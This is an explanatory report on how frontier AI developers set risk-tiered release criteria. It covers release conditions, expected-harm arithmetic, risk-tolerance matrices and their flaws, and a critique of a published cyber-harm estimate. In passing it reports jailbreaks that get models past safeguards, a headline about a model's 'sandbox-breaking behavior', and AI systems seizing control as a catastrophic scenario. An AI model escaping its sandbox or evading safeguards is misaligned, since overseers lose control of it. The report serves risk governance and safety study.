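# Risk-Tiered Release Criteria for Frontier AI When Harms Cannot Be Priced

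## What has to be decided before a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Before developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release a new one, they must decide who may use it, in what form, and with what safeguards. These decisions depend largely on the harm the model could do. A model that helps chemists design medicines can also help someone design a toxin, and a model that finds software flaws for maintainers will find the same flaws for a thief. The developer or its regulator therefore needs a rule for how much risk of harm to accept, called a release criterion. Under a risk-tiered criterion, the decision-maker sorts the estimated risk into bands and ties each band in advance to an action, such as full release, restricted access or no release.

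Rules like this are easiest to apply when every possible loss has a price, because the losses can then be added up. But some of the losses people fear most from AI, such as deaths and lasting damage to a society, have no agreed price. How much that matters depends on the kind of loss and on how widely the model spreads after release.

### The forms a release can take

A developer can release a model by degrees rather than all at once. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposes six levels of access, from fully closed, through staged release and hosted services, to files that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, lists seven, with finer distinctions such as whether outsiders may train a hosted model further. For a decision about dangerous capabilities, four release conditions cover most of what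 matters: internal use only, trusted access for vetted users, public access through the developer's servers, and open weights.

Internal use means that only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the model is already doing real work, even if this can look like no release at all, and often with fewer safeguards than any customer would meet. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model change experimental code or start training runs, which an outside chatbot cannot do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. The developer can switch off an internal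 model at any moment, but undoing the model's work is harder, especially if that work went into the next model.

Under trusted access, the developer gives a model to outside users it has vetted. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5, the version for the general public, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November successors. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research apply through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases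 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

With public access, anyone can send requests to the model, but it stays on the developer's machines, so the developer keeps a good deal of control. Fable 5.2 runs behind classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, which block tasks such as writing software exploits and most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that a different Anthropic model answers blocked requests. Screening also catches harmless requests. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and later recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. A developer can make that kind of adjustment for every user at once.

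The developer can also withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). In under three weeks, one underlying model had gone from public access to no customers at all and then back to trusted access. Withdrawal stops further use but doesn't undo what users have already done with the model's answers, which may include training another model on them (distillation).

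A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, lets anyone run the model on their own computers. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can then study and adapt one, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that determined users will find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Malicious users can also train the safeguards away, and a developer who finds a flaw can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

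This matters because open-weight models can be nearly as capable as closed ones. They lag by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the same report's February 2026 estimate. OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on one test of biological know-how relevant to weapons, a result cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

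The four conditions therefore differ in the consequences of a mistake. Until it publishes the weights, a developer can start with a few users, watch what happens, widen access in steps, and restrict it again if something goes wrong. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publication, so even "internal use only" is reversible only while the developer keeps them secure. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

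### Risk, expected harm and tolerance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, as safety engineers also do. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured in deaths, injuries or money, or given a rougher grade such as "severe".

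Suppose a developer is thinking about giving the public access to a model for a year, and worries about two kinds of cyberattack that the model might make possible. (The numbers are invented.) It puts the chance of an attack that costs $200 million at 1 in 100, and the chance of one that costs $50 billion at 1 in 10,000. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability:

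- Smaller attack: 1/100 × $200 million = $2 million
- Larger attack: 1/10,000 × $50 billion = $5 million
- Expected harm: $7 million

The attack that is a hundred times less likely contributes more than twice as much to the total, because it is so much worse.

Now the developer adds safeguards and estimates that they cut both likelihoods to a fifth, which lowers the expected harm to $1.4 million. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk. The release decision depends on this figure because it describes the model people will use.

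Whether $1.4 million is acceptable depends on the developer's risk tolerance, the most risk it has said in advance it will accept. A tolerance can cap expected harm or the probability of the worst events. Suppose this developer has committed to no more than a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of an attack that costs $10 billion or more. The model would fail without safeguards, because the chance is 1 in 10,000, but pass with them, because the chance falls to 1 in 50,000.

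This calculation leaves out benefits because Koessler and colleagues account for them one step earlier, when the decision-maker chooses the risk tolerance. A society might accept more risk from a technology that cures diseases than from one that makes better advertisements.

### Why the limit has to come first

No release is free of risk. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a model may be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon with its help. Safeguards do not eliminate the risk. Anthropic said in June that it suspected no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Every release therefore implies a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody has stated it.

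The reason to set the limit before testing is mostly about incentives. By the time the test results arrive, the developer has paid for the training, its customers are waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. Suppose the invented company's safeguards turn out to be weaker than it hoped, and the chance of the very large attack is estimated at 1 in 15,000. If the company has already written down a limit of 1 in 20,000, the model fails, and the company has to add safeguards or choose a narrower release condition. Without a written limit, someone will argue that 1 in 15,000 is small enough, and it will be hard to show that they are wrong. Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they count protection against it among the main advantages of setting a limit beforehand. Standard risk management also sets the criteria first. *Open Problems in Frontier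 AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, estimates the risk, compares the two, and repeats the process with more safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Sixteen AI companies accepted the principle in Seoul in 2024, when they promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable.

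Setting a limit in advance shifts some of the temptation from changing the limit to changing the estimate. A company that cannot argue about the 1 in 20,000 limit can still press its assessors to lower an estimate of 1 in 15,000, and there is so little data on harms from AI that they have plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack so that no single assessor can manipulate the overall estimate.

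When no limit on risk has been agreed, a developer and a government may end up disputing how much is too much after customers already have the model, as happened in the June shutdown. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had to infer that it was about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same software flaws without it, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases in the industry if applied as a general standard. This is only Anthropic's version, and the government may have known more than it wrote.

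Someone must also decide who should set the limit. At present, developers largely set their own. Koessler and colleagues think regulators would be the most legitimate choice, because most of the people who would bear the harm are not the developer's customers or shareholders.

### Three things "cannot be priced" can mean

The invented example was easy in one respect, because the damage from both attacks could be measured in dollars. Cost-benefit analysis, the usual way to weigh options, depends on a common measure like this, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify. But people say that a harm "cannot be priced" for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

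**Harms to trust and rights have no agreed unit of measurement.** A model that spreads convincing falsehoods across a country may wear down people's trust in each other and in their institutions. A model that screens job applicants may discriminate against some of them, and so violate their rights. It is unclear whether to count incidents, people affected or points on a survey. Koessler and colleagues say that harms such as discrimination and disinformation need suitable metrics before anyone can set a limit on them, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that harms to rights or trust may seem impossible to compare with economic or physical ones. A harm without a unit may be left out of the total when a release is decided, making the model look safer than it is.

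**A money value exists, but people dispute its use.** Deaths are the main case. They can be counted, and governments put a money value on them, usually the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. People disagree about whether a figure based on choices about small risks to oneself should be used in a decision that exposes strangers to a risk they did not choose. The dispute matters for release because changing the value per life can change whether a model with the same estimated death toll passes.

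**The loss is so large or so permanent that the usual expected-loss calculation fails.** Human extinction is the extreme case. Another is a permanent loss of self-government, in which a small group or AI systems themselves take control of a society and its people never regain it. Someone could assign a number to either loss, but multiplying that number by a probability may not give a sensible guide to action. If the loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs every benefit of the release, but if the decision-maker rounds that chance down to zero, the decision ignores the worst outcome. A permanent loss may also leave nobody able to correct a bad estimate in the ordinary way, by noticing the damage, withdrawing the model and setting a stricter limit for the next one.

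One event can raise all three problems. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, people would disagree about what value to put on the lives lost, and there would be no unit for measuring the collapse of trust in governments that failed to stop it. If the death toll were extreme enough, humanity might never recover.

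## How does a risk-tolerance matrix lead to a release decision?

A risk-tolerance matrix expresses a tiered criterion as a grid, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The decision-maker first assigns every cell to a tier. To make a release decision, assessors then estimate the model's risk, find the matching cell and follow that tier's rule. Most of the judgment goes into setting up the grid, and most of the difficulty comes from models that fall close to a boundary or carry several risks at once.

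### Drawing the grid

The developer first has to settle which harms the grid covers. Koessler and colleagues say a limit must specify a type of harm, a time span, a territory and a rule about causes. Twelve months fits the business year, but a group may need several years to build a biological weapon, and a one-year limit would miss that harm. Cyberattacks can strike anywhere, so the territory may have to be the whole world. For causes, they borrow a legal test under which a harm counts only if it would not have happened without the model. They add that a limit might cover only direct harm, which would exclude job losses caused by AI.

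Suppose a developer picks deaths in a single event, anywhere in the world, that would not have happened without the model, in the year after release. It makes each band ten times as large as the one before, and fills in the cells. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chance per year | 1–9 deaths | 10–99 deaths | 100–999 deaths | 1,000 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Risky | Dangerous | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
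| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Acceptable | Risky | Dangerous | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Risky | Dangerous |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Risky |

The pattern runs diagonally because a tenfold rise in deaths and a tenfold fall in likelihood roughly cancel out. Where to put the boundary between one diagonal and the next is a value judgment, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. The developer then writes an action rule for each tier:

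| Tier | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Release as proposed. |
| Risky | Release as proposed, but never as open weights. Monitor use and estimate the risk again every three months. |
| Dangerous | No public access and no open weights. Trusted access may go ahead if the board approves. |
| Unacceptable | No release. Stop internal use too, except for work on safeguards. |

The developer now proposes to give the public access to a new model. Its assessors estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack that kills about 300 people, which puts the proposal in the Dangerous tier. The developer adds classifiers that block dangerous requests, and the estimate falls to 1 in 8,000, but the proposal stays in the same cell. Identity checks on new accounts reduce the estimate to 1 in 20,000. This moves the proposal to the Risky tier, so the release can go ahead with monitoring.

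If the developer had been unable to reduce the risk below 1 in 8,000, it could have offered the model only to vetted users. It would first have had to estimate the risk of that narrower release separately, because each tier applies to a specific combination of model, release condition and safeguards.

### Tiers over the life of a model

The four tier names come from an example in *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. In the memo's example cut-offs, a developer might accept an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm but refuse a 95% chance, and might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but refuse a 5% chance.

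These figures illustrate little more than the form of a rule, because what they permit depends on what "serious" means. If it means a hundred deaths, the 1% in the memo's acceptable range is ten times the level at which the invented developer refuses to release. Caputo and colleagues do say that each category should correspond to a quantity.

They recommend classifying a model several times, starting before it is trained. A developer can forecast roughly what the model will be able to do from its planned computing power, data and design, and give it a provisional tier. Some safeguards have to start at that point, such as protecting the weights from theft during training. The developer tests the model at checkpoints during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and again when that stage ends. The developer tests it once more after post-training, which includes teaching the model to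 refuse dangerous requests.

Classification continues after release because a new jailbreak, a newly skilled criminal group or better software built around the model can move the model into a higher tier even though its weights have not changed. The developer can then add safeguards or withdraw access, unless it has published the weights.

On how to define the tiers, Caputo and colleagues give an order of preference:

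1. **Quantities.** Assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of harm wherever they can. Cybersecurity suits this best, because there is a record of attacks from before AI, many victims report incidents, and minor AI-enabled attacks on weak systems will probably come before major ones.
2. **Scenarios.** Where the nature of a risk rules out numbers, assessors describe a representative set of bad outcomes. The full scenario marks the top tier and partial versions of it mark the lower ones.
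3. **Capabilities.** Where even scenarios fail, the tiers depend on what the model can do.

The memo describes damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as seemingly qualitative by nature, so the tiers would define these harms with scenarios instead of an invented unit. Someone still has to decide how much of a scenario counts as "dangerous", and two panels could easily disagree.

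The memo leaves open who should choose the safeguards. A developer could pick whichever ones reduce the risk enough at the lowest cost, which rewards it for finding cheaper methods. Or a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think such requirements may work better while the science is young, and suggest security for the weights as one candidate. If safeguards cannot bring the risk down to an acceptable level, they say the developer should not deploy the model. As long as attackers can remove or evade safeguards, some very capable models may stay in the top tier whatever safeguards the developer adds.

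### Turning a tolerance into measurements

Engineers can measure how well a model performs on a set of hacking tasks, or how often users get past its safeguards, but no test of a model produces a result like "1 in 20,000 per year". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes a way to translate the tolerance into measurements engineers can make.

A key risk indicator stands in for the danger, and is usually a score on a capability test. A key control indicator stands in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the number of jailbroken requests per month. The developer sets thresholds for them in pairs, so that if the model reaches a given score, the safeguards must reach a given level. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must protect its weights to "security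 level 3" to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. If the developer keeps the 1% tolerance but can only manage weaker security, the model has to stay below a lower score. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this position, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks. If a model has already reached the score and the safeguards are inadequate, they recommend halting development until the safeguards are strong enough.

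A developer can do much of this work before the model is finished, leaving only the measurements for afterward. But the method depends on correctly linking test scores to harm. To find that link, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which task a model would have to complete to raise a cybercrime group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. They acknowledge that such links are hard to establish with current methods. If the experts get the link wrong, a developer can meet both thresholds and still exceed its risk tolerance without knowing it.

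The method can also handle some harms that are hard to measure, because a tolerance can limit the probability of a described event instead of the amount of harm. One example given is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the same ideas, a stated tolerance and paired indicators, to grade developers' published policies.

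### Where matrices go wrong

The smallest useful matrix splits likelihood at 1% and severity at 100 deaths, scores each axis 1 or 2, and multiplies the two scores.

| | Likelihood (score) | Deaths (score) | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.9% (1) | 990 (2) | 2 | 8.9 |
| Risk B | 1.1% (2) | 110 (2) | 4 | 1.2 |

Risk A has about seven times the expected deaths of risk B, but half the score. If a score of 4 means no release and a score of 2 means release with monitoring, the developer holds back the safer model and releases the more dangerous one. Risk A scores low because its likelihood is just below the cutoff, and the score doesn't reflect that it would kill nine times as many people.

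*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) studies the mathematics of risk matrices and identifies this kind of reversal as one of several faults. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which Cox calls range compression. Because severity categories need interpretation when the consequences are uncertain, two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

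Part of the problem is multiplying the scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that the scores only rank the bands, so a severity score of 2 does not mean twice as many deaths as a score of 1. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses the matrix in an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The matrix arguably rates the weekly leak as the higher risk, although the smaller, more frequent one adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

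Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument with a two-by-two matrix in which frequency falls steadily as severity rises. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, are split into low and high at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A harm with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both axes, so it rates as low risk, and frequency times severity is 0.14. A harm with frequency 0.1 and severity 0.65 rates as medium, but its product is only 0.065. The matrix misorders every pair of low-rated and medium-rated harms, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Harms from AI may well follow a similar pattern, with many small frauds and very few catastrophes.

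It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data in which the more severe infections were indeed rarer. They found range compression, with risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same low-risk tier. But the matrix did rank the observed medium risks above the low ones. The researchers found a reversal only after they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones.

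Careful design helps. Krisper lists three conditions that Cox set for a consistent matrix:

- Every risk in the lowest tier is smaller than every risk in the highest.
- A small change in an estimate cannot move a risk straight from the lowest tier to the highest.
- Risks in the same tier are of roughly the same size.

Even the first condition takes care to meet. JPT's *Risk management*, an oil-industry article, reports that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

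The hypothetical developer's four-tier grid passes the first two tests. Nothing in the Acceptable tier exceeds 0.01 expected deaths a year, and nothing in the Unacceptable tier falls below 0.1. It fails the third badly because the last column, which covers the most severe harms, has no upper limit. A 1 in 200,000 annual chance of 10 million deaths lands in the Risky tier, so the developer is allowed to give the public access. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year, 500 times that of the smallest risk the developer refuses outright.

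### Repairs, and what they cost

The simplest repair is to define every band with numbers and to add more bands, especially at the severe end. Numerical definitions keep two assessors from reading "serious" differently, and narrower bands reduce range compression. But a small change in an estimate can still move a model across a band boundary, and very narrow bands make little sense when assessors cannot tell a 1 in 5,000 chance from a 1 in 50,000 chance.

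A developer can also replace the cells with a curve that gives the highest acceptable likelihood for each number of deaths. On the curve, risk A would no longer look better than risk B. According to Koessler and colleagues, some regulators make the curve steeper, so that the acceptable likelihood falls faster than the number of deaths rises. This reflects a particular aversion to very large accidents.

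Krisper would abandon matrices. Assessors would instead estimate a range for each input, simulate many possible outcomes, plot the chance of exceeding each level of loss, and compare the result with the losses the organisation has said it will tolerate. This is difficult for frontier AI because it requires probabilities, which are scarce, and a measure of loss, which harms to trust and rights lack. A matrix is also visibly rough, whereas Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

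Safety margins deal with uncertainty more directly. If the assessors think their estimate of 1 in 20,000 could be wrong by a factor of four, the true figure might be 1 in 5,000, which is back in the Dangerous tier. A developer that classifies by the upper end of the range would need an estimate below 1 in 40,000 to treat the model as Risky. Caputo and colleagues recommend margins that match the likely measurement error and grow in the higher tiers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

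Margins also become less useful when experts disagree widely. If their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, a margin wide enough to cover them all will push almost every capable model into the top tier, and the tiers will no longer help anyone choose between models.

### When a model carries many risks

A frontier model might assist with cyberattacks, weapons and fraud, and also treat some users unfairly. A developer that looks up each risk separately in the matrix may find each one tolerable and still be taking too much risk in total.

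Suppose the assessors describe twenty separate attacks, each with a 1 in 15,000 chance per year of killing about 500 people. In the invented grid, each one is Risky, so public release can go ahead. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 1 in 750, which is Unacceptable. The result therefore depends on whether the assessors describe the same danger as one scenario or as twenty. This is why Koessler and colleagues say that limits should be stricter when each covers fewer scenarios. They cite American rules for rocket launches, which replaced separate limits for three hazards with one combined limit about equal to their sum.

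A developer cannot add up risks using their tier labels, because no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. An international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues lists this among the weaknesses of matrices. The developer has to add up the underlying estimates instead, allowing for attacks that make each other more likely.

Risks also add up across companies, and Caputo and colleagues note that society bears the combined risk from all developers. If ten developers each accept a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, the public faces a chance of about 1 in 1,000, which won't appear in any one developer's matrix.

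Ziosi and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a release. They find that developers' policies mostly cover risks one at a time and include little about the total risk. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a strict rule for the related problem of deciding who may use a system. They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, and its intended use and safety record, then assign it the highest tier it receives on any of these. A system offered for education still goes in the frontier tier if its capability belongs there.

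The opposite approach lets one risk offset another. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept an added risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. A developer could then argue that its model helps defenders fix enough software flaws to make up for some added danger from biological weapons. The developer would have to say how much software security makes up for a given increase in biological risk, and the people who gain from safer software may not be the people a biological weapon would kill.

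A veto is the better rule when harms have no common unit, because it doesn't require weighing one kind of harm against another. However, it doesn't limit total risk, since twenty risks that are each tolerable never trigger it. A developer therefore needs both a veto for each kind of harm and a cap on the total for harms that share a unit, such as deaths.

### Should the matrix have the last word?

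Koessler and colleagues think a risk-tolerance matrix should not determine release decisions, at least for now. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely primarily on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates should inform both decisions without determining either.

Their main reason is that the estimates are unreliable. Data are scarce, the worst events are rare or unforeseen, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take the same view of their own calculation of expected harm from cyberattacks, and they say it does not determine release decisions.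 Vatanpour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about matrices in public health.

A limit that informs the release decision without determining it can still have definite consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing it could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. It could also trigger further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

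The case for a binding rule is that it stops a company from commissioning an estimate and then ignoring it, and preserves the protection against motivated reasoning. An advisory limit weakens both. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to also consider whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon, which allows commercial pressure to influence the decision again.

An estimate too unreliable to justify blocking a release is also too unreliable to show that the release is safe. The decision should then depend on which mistake the developer can correct. Wrongly holding a model back does real harm, possibly including delays to medical advances, but the developer can reverse the decision when better evidence comes in. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights. This difference favours a binding rule for open weights and the top tier, and more room for judgment in the middle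 tiers, where the developer can still withdraw the model.

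## Can the expected harm of a release be calculated?

A tiered rule needs an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues published one for cyberattacks in July 2026. They estimated, in dollars, the damage that one frontier model would add each year under every release condition from open weights to internal use, which makes theirs the fullest public attempt so far. The arithmetic is easy to check by hand, but most of the inputs are guesses, and the result depends little on how good the model is at hacking.

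### One kind of attack, worked through

For each kind of attack, the researchers multiply three numbers:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

Anterola and colleagues start from a world without AI, in which cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. That figure comes from an early 2026 estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on security, so it includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

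They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to state attacks on national infrastructure. Then they ask how many more attempts a publicly available model would bring, and how often those attempts would succeed. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the numbers are:

- Without AI: 50,000 attempts × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion
- Added by the model: 10% of 50,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

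The 0.60 comes from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, did so in two of ten. Both companies have since released newer models, so the results describe models from the spring of 2026.

Success in a simulation also doesn't reliably predict success against a real company. The researchers estimate the same chance again by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each stage of an attack, and get 0.084. They leave the sevenfold gap between the two estimates as an open question. With the lower figure, the model would add about $1.7 billion in this row instead of $12 billion.

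No test supports the 10%, which the researchers assumed. They also assumed the number of attempts and the harm per success, choosing values that would make the ten rows add up to $500 billion. The row counts only new attacks. If the existing 50,000 attempts also began to succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%, that would add another $20 billion.

### Totals for each form of release

The ten rows add up to $67.9 billion a year for public access. Anterola and colleagues calculate the totals for the other release conditions by scaling each row by an exposure multiplier, the ratio of harm under that condition to harm under public access.

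| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Open weights get the highest multiplier because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The multiplier for trusted access varies with the attacker, because vetting may turn away nearly every petty criminal but still let in a state agency that poses as a legitimate customer.

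The researchers compare these totals with a $1 billion benchmark taken from California law. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 0.0147, so safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Trusted access meets the benchmark because it leaves about 0.5%, but safety filters don't because they leave about 58%.

The 1.5% target depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime. It loosens to about 7% if that cost is $100 billion a year and tightens to about 0.7% if it is $1 trillion. But even a rough target gives an auditor something to check. Anterola and colleagues break the multiplier down into the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's capability they can use, how fast they can work and how often monitoring misses them, plus an allowance for leaks. A developer that offers trusted access could measure at least some of these, for instance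 by sending fake applicants through its own vetting.

### Does the result hold up?

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their multipliers are guesses and call them targets for an audit. Their favorable result for trusted access is therefore more an assumption than a finding. Trusted access would also fail if vetting and monitoring let through just over three times as much as they assumed. The multiplier of 2 for open weights is equally uncertain, and it covers only one year, so it leaves out the harm that published weights go on adding in later years.

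The model's tested skill has little effect on the estimated total. If a model never completes the simulated attack and adds nothing to the two kinds of attack that depend on that test, the total is still $49.9 billion, because the researchers' assumptions about phishing, fraud and other common crimes don't depend on the test result. If a model completes the simulation every time, the total is $79.9 billion, about 1.6 times as much.

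A $1 billion benchmark would therefore also bar much weaker models from public access. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed fewer than two of the 32 steps on average, though with a smaller computing budget. By the same arithmetic, its expected harm would have been about fifty times the benchmark. The benchmark equals 0.2% of what cybercrime already costs, and almost any popular tool that saves criminals some time could add that much.

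The $67.9 billion benchmark is an annual total, while the legal figure applies to a single incident. Most of the total comes from small crimes. The largest entry is nearly two million thefts of $10,000 each, which don't count as a billion-dollar incident however many there are. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the annual total only as a reference point.

Their inputs allow a fairer comparison. Only two of the ten kinds of attack, both of national importance, cost more than $1 billion on average. The model adds about 1.4 attempts a year at these, but nearly all fail, so the chance of an extra billion-dollar incident is about 1 in 380 per year. However, the inputs also imply that about once every three years there would be an extra attack that spreads through a shared supplier, costing $500 million on average. If one in ten of those cost twice the average, the chance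 of an extra billion-dollar incident would rise to about 1 in 27 per year. The calculation uses only averages, so it cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Defenders can use the model too, but Anterola and colleagues set that benefit to zero. As a check, they suppose that defensive AI cancels 75% of the added harm from the most common crimes, which leaves $30.7 billion in harm. If it cancels all of the added harm from those crimes, $18.25 billion remains. That is still far above the benchmark, so they conclude that public access fails in both cases.

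That check is too narrow because it counts only defenders' effect on the crime that AI adds. Better defences would also reduce the $500 billion of crime that happens anyway, and a 14% reduction would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Nobody knows whether public access to a strong model would achieve that. But the claim that public access does more harm than good needs an estimate of both, and this calculation estimates only the harm.

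The ranking of release conditions by expected harm is more believable than the estimated amounts. Open weights are very unlikely to expose the world to less misuse than vetted access does. But that ranking was fairly obvious before anyone calculated it, and a release decision depends on how much the expected harms differ.

Anterola and colleagues base their practical proposal on a model's completion rate in the simulated attack rather than on the dollar figures. They suggest that developers add safeguards once that rate, measured at a fixed computing budget, is distinguishable from zero. They use a confidence interval so that one lucky run doesn't trigger the rule, but the lower end of the interval they chose is above zero after any success, so a single completion would still trigger it. The rule does separate stronger models from weaker ones, which the dollar total barely does.

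### Asking experts for the numbers

Anterola and colleagues say that a mature version of their calculation would replace their own guesses with structured expert judgment and measured data. They borrow the structure of the calculation from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who set out six steps:

1. Choose a representative set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
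2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI, using past incidents.
4. Pick a test that indicates what an AI model can do.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total harm in that scenario.

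The fifth step is the difficult one. Experts are typically asked to assume that a particular test task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete some part of an attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in an earlier pilot with a single set of cybersecurity tasks and judged it promising (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

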